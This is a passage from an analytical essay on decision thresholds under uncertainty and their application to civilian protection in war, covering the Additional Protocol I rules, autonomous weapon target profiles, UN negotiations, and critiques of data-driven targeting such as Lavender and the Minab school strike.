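Adding *p*C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If acting wrongly is 99 times as bad as failing to act, the threshold is 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) prove a more general version of this rule, in which correct decisions can also have harms or benefits.

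Reaching a probability of 0.99 is hard when the category is rare. In the example above, the odds that a randomly chosen person belongs are 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely for a member as for anyone else (90% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 49, a probability of 27%, as before. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the evidence would have to be 99 × 49 = 4,851 times as likely for a member as for anyone else. Two flags from independent systems of this quality would multiply the odds by only 324, while three would multiply them by 5,832, which is enough. But three readings from one phone are not independent evidence about its owner, because they will all be wrong if the owner has lent it to a friend.

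### Presumption rules as thresholds

A presumption rule, such as the rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, looks like a threshold of this kind. Someone who will act only if the chance of error is at most 1% is in effect treating a wrongful action as 99 times as bad as a wrongful failure to act. In general, a threshold *T* implies a ratio of *T*/(1 − *T*), so 0.95 implies 19 to 1 and 0.999 implies 999 to 1. If "doubt" meant any doubt at all, the threshold would be 1 and nobody could act. Reading the rule this way is useful because the system's builders then have to name a number that others can criticize.

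A score means little unless it is calibrated. A score of 0.99 is calibrated if 99% of the people who receive it belong to the category. Suppose that developers calibrate a system on a test set in which half the people belong, and a police force then uses it on a population in which 2% do. If nothing else changes, only 67% of the people who score 0.99 will now belong. An operator who takes the score at face value will expect one in a hundred of them to be outside the category, when about one in three are.

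The kind of evidence can matter as well as its strength. If 1,000 people are in a warehouse, 999 of them are looting it, and phone records show only who was there, then each person has a 99.9% chance of being a looter. Many lawyers would still refuse to convict anyone on this evidence, because it doesn't distinguish the innocent person from the rest. A threshold on *p* alone doesn't address this objection.

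Treating wrongs as costs that benefits elsewhere can offset also raises a moral problem. If a missed attacker would kill 99 people, and cost means the number of innocent deaths, the threshold for killing a suspect falls to a 1% probability that the suspect is an attacker. Someone who believes that innocent people have a right not to be killed will reject that result. If C_FP is then raised until the answer looks right, the threshold is no longer derived from the costs.

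One could instead cap the false positive rate and detect as many members as the cap allows. Hardt and Recht prove that, under mild conditions, the best rule is again a threshold on the strength of the evidence. Their proof constructs a pair of penalties, one for each kind of error, that would make the same threshold optimal. A cap therefore implies a relative weight for the two errors, even if the people who chose it never considered one.

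A decision rule can wrong people even when its predictions are always correct. Hardt and Recht imagine an employer who can perfectly predict how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years, and who hires those above a certain number. This hiring rule disadvantages people who will take the parental leave that the company itself offers. Applying the cost rule would not reveal the problem, because there are no false positives or false negatives to count.

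### Referring doubtful cases

Some systems can abstain, referring a case instead of flagging or passing the person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form of a rule for this choice that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong verdict of either kind has a loss of 1, a referral has a loss of *c*, and *p* is the probability that the person belongs to the category. Flagging has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and passing has an expected loss of *p*, so referral has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the system flags people when *p* is above 0.8, passes them when it is below 0.2 and refers the rest. If *c* is 0.5 or more, referral never reduces the expected loss.

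The same comparison works when the two errors have unequal costs, and the referral band then runs from *c*/C_FN to 1 − *c*/C_FP. If a false positive costs 99, a false negative costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.5, the system should refer everyone whose probability is between 0.5 and about 0.995. The option to refer therefore raises the threshold for acting without review from 0.99 to about 0.995.

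Abstaining takes up the reviewer's time, delays the decision and burdens the person under review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the penalty for abstaining varies from case to case. This is realistic, since a request for a passport is a minor nuisance to someone who has one but may shut out someone who doesn't. The benefit of abstaining depends on what the reviewer can find out. A reviewer who sees only the system's score will add work and delay but no information.

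*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice, and that people usually don't know the error costs either. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Pietraszek's method limits the share of cases that the system may refer, which suits an office with a fixed number of reviewers.

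Abstention helps most when errors cluster near the decision boundary. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, the chance of a wrong verdict is 50% at a score of 0.5, 10% at 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. Errors also cluster near the edge of a geofence. If location errors across the fence line follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 metres, a phone 5 metres outside has a 40% chance of appearing inside. The chance falls to 16% at 20 metres and 2% at 40 metres. About a quarter of the area of a circle with a 150-metre radius lies within 20 metres of its edge, so borderline readings would be common.

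Real location errors can be larger than this model predicts. A legal brief quoted by Malwarebytes warned that the Virginia warrant could have captured someone "hundreds of feet outside the geofence", but under the model a phone 200 feet outside has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing inside. Referring readings near the fence would still catch many such mistakes. It wouldn't have helped Molina if the other device really was at the murder scene, because the location would have been correct and only the inference about who was holding the device wrong.

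## Civilians: what the law asks and what a weapon can sense

When a weapon can't determine whether a man in a field is a soldier, it may have no way to consult a person, especially if jamming has cut its radio link. It must then either attack or hold its fire, whereas a website that can't determine someone's age can request a passport. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules for deciding whether to attack in wars between states. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts some of its rules as customary law.

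### The legal test

Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion and requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Under the same article, a civilian population keeps its civilian character even if some fighters live among it, so standing near a fighter doesn't make a civilian a lawful target.

Three other articles complete the test. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to call off the attack if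 it becomes apparent that the target isn't.

Let *M* mean that a person belongs to the enemy's fighting forces, *D* that they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and *H* that they are *hors de combat*. Leaving aside the separate rules on harm to bystanders, an attacker may aim at the person only if

(*M* or *D*) and not *H*

holds at the moment of the attack. *M* may stay true for years, but *H* can become true in a second.

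If an attacker can't tell whether *M* is true, the treaty requires the attacker to presume it is false, and the ICRC's 2009 guidance applies the same presumption to *D*. There is no such presumption for *H*, because Article 41 protects only a person whom the attacker recognizes, or should recognize in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A designer who gave every condition the same threshold would therefore misread the treaty.

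Governments also disagree on how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon's law of war manual long rejected the presumption as a binding rule, but since 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Two allied armies could therefore set different thresholds for the same weapon and each defend its choice.

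### What counts as direct participation

The ICRC's 2009 guidance gives three criteria, and an act must meet all of them.

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
2. Direct causation: the act itself, or a coordinated military operation of which it is an integral part, is likely to cause that harm directly.
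3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun firing at the front takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not, because too many steps separate the trip from the harm. A camera above the road might identify the truck and even the crates, but the legal difference depends on where the truck is going and what will happen there.

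The third criterion, belligerent nexus, is even harder for a sensor to assess, because a shot fired in self-defense produces the same muzzle flash as any other. According to the guidance, a householder who shoots at soldiers trying to murder her family isn't taking part in hostilities, because defending oneself against unlawful violence lacks that nexus.

The guidance also treats members of organized armed groups as targets for as long as their regular role is to fight, which it calls a continuous combat function. It isn't binding, and some military lawyers consider it too narrow, partly because it usually doesn't treat people who assemble improvised bombs in a workshop as targets. A developer who labels training images of such a workshop has to take a side in that dispute.

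### From pressure plates to image recognition

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or sound. It strikes without further human choice when the readings match a set of conditions called a target profile.

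Landmines have the simplest profile. An anti-personnel mine may need only a few kilograms of pressure, so a child can set it off as easily as a soldier can. Anti-vehicle mines usually need well over 100 kilograms, so most people can walk over one safely, but a loaded school bus will set it off.

Other weapons use features that few civilians have. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that the American navy has used the radar-guided Phalanx gun since 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Phalanx searches for incoming threats, evaluates them and fires without operator input during the engagement. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, home in on the emissions of air-defence radars. The newest profiles come from machine learning, where a model learns the features from labelled pictures of tanks, launchers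 or people without anyone writing them down.

Even a profile for fast-moving military objects can go wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the jet's flight matched broad criteria for one. The jet's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed too. The battery's human crew relied on the classification and fired.

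Suppose one munition is designed to detect tracked vehicles with a turret and a hot engine, and another to detect human shapes carrying something the length of a rifle. Each can sense some of what the law requires.

| Legal element | Profile for a vehicle | Profile for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Military object, or member of the fighting forces | Mostly yes, since few civilians drive tanks | Weak evidence, since farmers and guards also carry rifles |
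| Belongs to the enemy | Sometimes, from the model or markings | Only if a uniform or badge is visible |
| Direct part in hostilities | Seldom matters, since a tank is a lawful target anyway | Shooting may be visible, but its purpose isn't |
| Surrendered or incapacitated | A crew climbing out may be visible, but not a wounded crew inside | Raised hands may be visible, but many injuries aren't |
| Civilians close enough to be harmed | Only those in the sensor's view | Only those in the sensor's view |

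The vehicle profile does better largely because some vehicles, such as tanks, are what lawyers call military objectives by nature. Recognizing a tank is nearly enough to establish its legal status. Recognizing the kind of object is not enough when objects become targets through their purpose or use, such as a house with a sniper in it or a pickup truck carrying mortar rounds. The ICRC considers the cues for these objects too dependent on context for a generalized profile. The person profile has the same difficulty in every case because no human body is military by nature.

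More training images would help a model tell a rifle from a rake, but not a fighter's rifle from a shepherd's, because the two produce the same readings. The best remedy is often to restrict where the weapon operates. A crude profile that would be useless in a village may be accurate in an area no shepherd can enter. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons in use today work under such restrictions. Militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC worries that armies are now loosening these limits.

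### Who verifies the target

Sari asks who carries out the duty in Article 57 when nobody knows in advance which object the weapon will strike. He starts with NATO's procedure for planned attacks, in which staff locate a possible target, describe it, check the intelligence and review whether attacking it would be lawful. After the review, the target can go on a list for attack, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Just before firing, the attackers must still confirm that the object in front of them is the listed target. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process. Sari therefore argues that people always share in selecting the target, because they chose the category that the weapon looks for.

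He divides verification into four elements:

- information gathering, which means collecting facts about a possible target;
- reliability assessment, which means judging how far to trust those facts;
- legal characterization, which means deciding whether the facts make it a lawful target;
- individuation, which means settling which actual person or object the attack will hit.

Sari maps these elements onto two configurations modelled on real systems. Two invented missions illustrate how the work might be divided. In one, analysts study a particular radar station for a week, a legal adviser approves it as a target, and a missile flies to its coordinates. People perform all four elements before launch.

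In the other case, a commander sends a munition to destroy enemy tanks in a valley over the next two hours. People gather intelligence about the valley, and the munition collects the final images. Engineers have measured the recognition model's error rate in trials, but during the flight only a confidence score indicates whether a particular image is trustworthy. The commander has decided that enemy tanks are lawful targets. The munition alone picks out the individual targets, and so applies the commander's legal decision to an object the commander has never seen.

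The ICRC's answer is that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes between activation and impact. On this view, people must make the legal judgements and can't delegate them to a machine. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it at activation. The dispute also affects the rule against excessive civilian harm, because an attacker can't weigh that harm against the value of a target before knowing what the target is.

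Sari's reading fits the wording of Article 57 better, since a commander can hardly verify an object that nobody has picked out yet. But a commander could still meet the ICRC's demand in the narrow set of cases where everything that might match the profile would be a lawful target. Whether that condition holds depends heavily on time. Suppose civilian tractors that the munition would mistake for tanks enter the valley at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one has arrived after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is 10% after one hour, 18% after two and 63% after ten. A judgement that was sound at launch therefore becomes steadily less reliable unless the weapon or a supervisor can detect the change and call off the strike.

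### Surrender as a test case

Surrender is a good test of an anti-personnel weapon because it reverses a person's legal position without changing their body. A soldier who puts down their rifle may stop matching a target profile of a human shape with a rifle, but still matches a profile of any human shape in a certain area.

In good light, a vision model can easily recognize some signs of surrender, such as raised hands or a white cloth. People also raise their hands to climb a wall or wave for help, but mistaking them for surrendering soldiers does the attacker little harm, while missing a real surrender kills someone who has given up. Injury is harder to detect. An unconscious soldier lying face down beside a rifle may give the same image and heat reading as a sniper taking aim.

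In its paper, the ICRC says that complying with the law is especially difficult in attacks on people because a person's legal status and protection can change rapidly before a strike. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, along with any whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand or predict. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommended limiting the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which would allow attacks on tanks but not on pickup trucks.

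Autonomous weapons have defenders, including the philosopher Nathan Wood. A defender can point out that artillery shells are legal even though they don't recognize surrender either. A frightened soldier may shoot at a sudden movement, whereas a machine has no life to protect and could wait and check again. There is some evidence that people can surrender to a machine that humans control. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signaled to a Ukrainian drone that he was surrendering, and its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow it.

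The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks. A gun crew has a reason to fire at a particular place, and an observer who sees white flags there can stop the next salvo. A munition that searches for human shapes targets whoever is still visible, including people who have come out with their hands up. The argument about fear is better, but it only shows that a designer could make a weapon that waits before attacking. Waiting gives the enemy time to shoot the weapon down or escape, so an army at war will be tempted to shorten the wait. The Bakhmut case supports remote control more than autonomy, because people interpreted the gestures.

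Article 41 protects a person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, but it does not state who or what would have to be capable of recognizing them. If the standard is what the weapon's own sensors can resolve, an army could reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. If the standard is what an attentive soldier on the spot would have seen, many autonomous weapons would fail it, but so might a good deal of long-range fire that states now regard as lawful. A middle reading would base the standard on what a commander could feasibly have arranged to see, so a commander could be faulted for choosing a weapon that senses too little. That reading seems the most sensible of the three, and a good enough anti-personnel weapon could meet it.

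Tests could show whether such a weapon exists. If it spared surrendering volunteers in all of 300 independent trials, testers could say with 95% confidence that its error rate in such trials was below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error. The volunteers would have to surrender as frightened people do, in smoke and at night, with one arm injured or without knowing where the weapon was. Even then, no volunteer could safely reproduce the injuries that make a real soldier unable to signal.

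### Emblems that a machine can read

Protected people could signal their status, rather than relying on a weapon to get better at inferring it. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal already signal it visually to people. An annex to Additional Protocol I also allows emblems made of materials that sensors can detect, and provides for a flashing blue light and radar transponder codes to identify medical aircraft. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem to mark the computers and networks of hospitals and aid organizations. One design, from ETH Zurich, uses cryptographic signatures to make the emblem hard to forge, and lets an attacker check for it without revealing that an attack is coming.

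According to the annex, these signals only help others identify people and objects that the law protects with or without them. So detecting a valid emblem is a strong reason not to fire, but failing to detect one is very little evidence that a person or object is unprotected.

Suppose a village has 90 civilians and 10 fighters, and 27 of the civilians carry beacons that can't be forged. Of the 73 people without a beacon, 63 are civilians, so the chance that a person without one is a civilian falls only from 90% to 86%. If 81 civilians carry beacons, only 9 of the 19 people without one are civilians, and the chance falls to 47%. Those nine have done nothing differently, but the scheme's success makes them look more like fighters to anyone who relies on it. They are likely to be people whom an aid agency didn't reach or whose batteries went flat. The presumption of civilian status still protects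 them, provided that the weapon's designers treat a missing beacon as grounds for doubt.

Fighters also sometimes pretend to have protected status in order to kill or capture an enemy, which the Protocol prohibits as perfidy. A signature can prove that a health ministry issued a transponder, but not that the transponder is still in an ambulance or that the ambulance isn't carrying ammunition. If a medical unit's own side uses it for harmful acts outside its humanitarian role, the unit loses its legal protection only after ignoring a warning from the attacker, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A weapon that learned from a few fakes to discount emblems would skip this warning.

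A beacon also reveals its carrier's location to everyone, which is useful if the enemy respects hospitals but dangerous if the enemy bombs them deliberately. Civilians who distrust the attacker therefore have good reason not to carry one, so a missing beacon is even weaker evidence that someone is not a civilian.

### Negotiations at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked through a draft known as the rolling text, which its chair kept revising.

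The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under it, states should restrict autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, limit how long they operate and how many attacks they make, and keep a way to switch them off in time. Restrictions of this kind can make a crude profile safer. The draft contained no specific rule on surrender or on doubt about a person's status, and relied on existing law for both.

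Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should require it to "identify" its targets. The ICRC warned that the word could be read as covering only weapons that set their own target profiles, which would exclude many existing systems. The December draft addressed this by stating that a weapon can still qualify if a human operator sets the target's parameters.

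In early September 2026 the experts adopted a final report by consensus. According to Sari's blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report's definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari points out that under the looser wording a distant sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed data into an attack, and that armies might then have to review the sensor's legality too.

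The report requires human control and judgement, but the experts cut much from it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists among the cuts references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, adds that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair describes a related requirement that survived, that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. Russia's delegate told the same meeting that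 he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide what form human control takes.

The review conference in November had to decide whether to turn this material into a treaty. By then, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), but the decision required consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol was weakened during the last night. At around two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, that phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate", reportedly because Russia objected to the original wording.

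On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. For now, an army that wants to use an anti-personnel target profile has to justify it under the existing law of war, and largely decides for itself how much doubt should stop the weapon from firing.

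## Civilians: inferring status from data about people and places

Armies often decide that someone is a combatant well before they launch a weapon, using data about how people behave, whom they phone and where they live. From about 2008 the CIA carried out signature strikes in Pakistan, which were drone attacks on people whose names it didn't know but whose behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in 2012 that some State Department officials thought the patterns were too loose, and joked that the CIA would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. Sceptics pointed out that men loading fertilizer onto a truck might be bomb makers or farmers.

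Becker and Shane also reported that, when counting the dead, the government in effect treated every military-age male killed in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. In 2016 the Obama administration denied that it classed all such men as combatants. It estimated that 473 strikes outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants, while outside groups' estimates ranged from about 200 to about 900.

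If the 2012 report was right, the counting rule reversed the presumption of civilian status and also hid the resulting errors. If a strike killed ten men, four of them farmers, the record would list all ten as combatants. Training a model on such records would teach it to classify men standing near a militant as militants.

Analysts can mistake a civilian for a combatant even with better surveillance. On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving such a car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. He gave colleagues a lift, picked up a laptop bag and loaded containers of water to take home. The analysts thought he had visited an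 Islamic State safe house and that the containers held explosives. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other people, seven of them children.

People made these judgements with hours of video, but a man running errands and a man preparing an attack look much the same from above. Suppose Ahmadi did six things that were each twice as likely for a bomber as for an ordinary driver. If the six were independent, together they would multiply the odds that he was a bomber by 2⁶, or 64. For a driver picked at random from a city with one bomber among 10,000 drivers, that gives a probability of about 0.6%. An analyst who already thought the chance was 50%, because of the tip about the car, would end up above 98%. Almost all of that certainty would come from the tip.

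### Lavender

The Israeli system Lavender reportedly applied similar reasoning to most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It used surveillance data to rate how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to Abraham (2024) in *‘Lavender’*, a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. According to the investigation, the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, and the system flagged up to 37,000 people.

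Nobody outside the military has seen the list of Lavender's inputs. Human Rights Watch looked for clues in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, which describes a very similar "target machine". Sariel's examples of suspicious features include belonging to a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. If Lavender used changes of phone or address, it would have been least reliable when the army most needed it, because on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave within 24 hours. People who flee their homes change addresses, and often phones, whether or not they have links to militants.

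One of Abraham's sources called the human review a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. At that pace, ten officers could review 37,000 names in less than three working days.

The Israeli military describes Lavender as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denies using artificial intelligence to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. But in a 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. A database can also hold scores, so both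 descriptions could be accurate. The accounts still conflict on whether analysts examined each name independently, and only the military's own records could settle that.

### Learning from known members only

The 2023 presentation described a method called positive-unlabeled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from labeled examples of both classes. An intelligence agency may have a list of people it believes to be members of an armed group, but it has no list of confirmed non-members, so everyone else is unlabeled, including the members it hasn't found.

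Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to learn from such data. Let *x* be a person's features. If the agency labels only real members, the chance that a person with features *x* has a label is

p(labeled | *x*) = p(member | *x*) × p(labeled | member, *x*).

A model can estimate the left-hand side, because the agency knows who has a label. If the labeled people are a random sample of all members, the last term is the same for everyone. Calling it *c* and dividing by it gives

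p(member | *x*) = p(labeled | *x*) / *c*.

For example, if the agency has found a quarter of the members, *c* is 0.25, and someone with a 10% chance of having a label has a 40% chance of being a member.

A list of known militants is very unlikely to be a random sample of militants. It contains the people an agency managed to find, who probably used their phones more, held higher ranks or knew others already on the list. In the invented population below, heavy and light phone users are equally likely to be members, but the agency has found 50% of the heavy users who are members and only 5% of the light users who are.

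| | Heavy phone users | Light phone users |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a label | 500 | 50 |
| Members without a label | 500 | 950 |
| Non-members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True share who are members | 50% | 50% |
| Share with a label | 25% | 2.5% |
| Estimated share who are members | 91% | 9% |

The agency has labeled 550 of the 2,000 members, so even if it knew the right average, it would divide by 0.275 and get the estimates in the last row. A search for new members looks only at people without a label. Among them, a third of the heavy phone users are members, compared with nearly half of the light phone users, so the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. This harms civilians with busy phones, such as taxi drivers, shopkeepers and aid coordinators.

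The method has a clear mathematical basis and works when its assumption holds, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh when it writes that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when applied to a large population. The organization's criticism of the labels is stronger. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender's training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, among them civil defence workers. The formula assumes that every labeled person is a member. If the labels include rescue workers, the model learns to find people who resemble them, and changing the value of *c* does not correct for that.

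Hamas also governed Gaza and employed clerks and police officers, so membership is the wrong category too if it includes everyone affiliated with the group. The ICRC interprets the law as allowing attacks on members of an armed group only if their regular role is to fight. Even a score that measured affiliation perfectly would flag many people whom it is illegal to attack.

### What a 10% error rate means

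Abraham reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found about 90% of them correct. At that rate, the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. This 10% error rate is a share of the people flagged, and the share of all non-members wrongly flagged would be much smaller. In a hypothetical population of one million adults with 40,000 members, 3,700 mistakes would be about 0.4% of the 960,000 non-members.

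Here, a rate of 0.4% means 3,700 people whom an army may bomb in error, though the same rate would be impressive for a spam filter. If staff checked 400 names, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 2,600 to 4,800.

The number of wrong flags could easily be higher than that. The sample tested the system at one threshold, and one of Abraham's sources said the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When officers lowered the threshold, the system began to flag police and civil defence workers. If, for example, the first 20,000 names were 90% right and the next 17,000 only 60% right, there would be 8,800 mistakes among the 37,000, or 24%. The checkers also had to decide which flags counted as correct. If they compared each name with the same intelligence that had produced the score, or accepted any link to Hamas, the 10% error rate leaves out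 the errors that matter most legally.

Checking that a target is male removes few of these mistakes, because a model that learned from lists of men will mostly flag men. If 90% of the 3,700 people wrongly flagged are male, the check removes 370 of them and leaves 3,330, which raises precision only from 90% to 91%. The officers were applying much the same proxy that Becker and Shane had described in American casualty counts, and neither test would identify a man of fighting age who wasn't a fighter as a civilian.

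### Phones in place of people

Before bombing someone on the list, the army had to find them. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, a third system called Where's Daddy? tracked people Lavender had flagged and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses such a tool, but says a mobile phone isn't a reliable proxy for a person, because people in war zones change phones and numbers at short notice.

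The risk of error grows when a strike depends on several inferences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a flagged man is a militant, a 90% chance that he is carrying the phone, and a 90% chance that he is still in the house when the bomb lands. If these are independent, all three are true only 73% of the time. Abraham's sources described cases in which the army bombed a house and killed the family although the intended target was elsewhere.

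The phone counts that the army reportedly used to mark neighbourhoods as empty also had weaknesses. Journalists who visited a command centre in Beersheba in October 2023 saw a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, coloured according to how many residents had left. The system behind the map tracked more than a million phones, mostly by cell tower. Israel had by then cut the power lines to Gaza, and the territory's only power station had run out of fuel, so the counts could miss residents who had no way to charge their phones.

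Counts of active phones can overstate how many people have left an area. In a hypothetical block with 1,000 residents and 500 working phones, 600 people leave after an evacuation order. The 400 who stay have 200 phones, but only one in four still has a charged battery and a signal, so the map shows 50 phones, down from 500. An officer who reads this as a 90% evacuation will expect to find 100 people in the block, when there are 400. The gap is probably wider in practice, since people who are too old, ill or poor to leave are also less likely to own a phone.

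In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this system, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Phone counts can correct an old census only if phones are still a fair guide to how many people are present, and they no longer were.

### The school in Minab

Information about buildings also goes out of date. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people who died there, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Teachers had announced that the school was closing because of the war, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect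 their children.

The school had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, summarizes press accounts of a preliminary American inquiry that attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. So the agency's database had once classified the building correctly, but the entry did not change when the building's use did.

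The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected. A planner in 2026 would have needed another source to discover the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones, and it is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison.

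O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Pentagon had still not released the official findings by 26 November, and that American officials speaking to the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard Corps base. Keaten (2026), in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, writes that independent experts reporting to the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and described the school as "clearly identifiable".

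Accounts differ on whether software contributed to the mistake. American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error rather than a result of new technology. By September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) had reported that Pentagon investigators considered reliance on AI-assisted targeting a contributing factor. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

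These accounts can be reconciled. Palantir could be right that nothing malfunctioned, since a platform that passes on an outdated entry is working as designed. But the platform also let planners use thousands of entries faster than anyone could recheck them. O'Connor reports 13,000 targets after one month. If only 1% of those had depended on a record as old as the one for Minab, 130 targets would have been wrong. Old records were a problem long before Maven, but an army that struck 20 targets a day had more time to look at a recent photograph of each.

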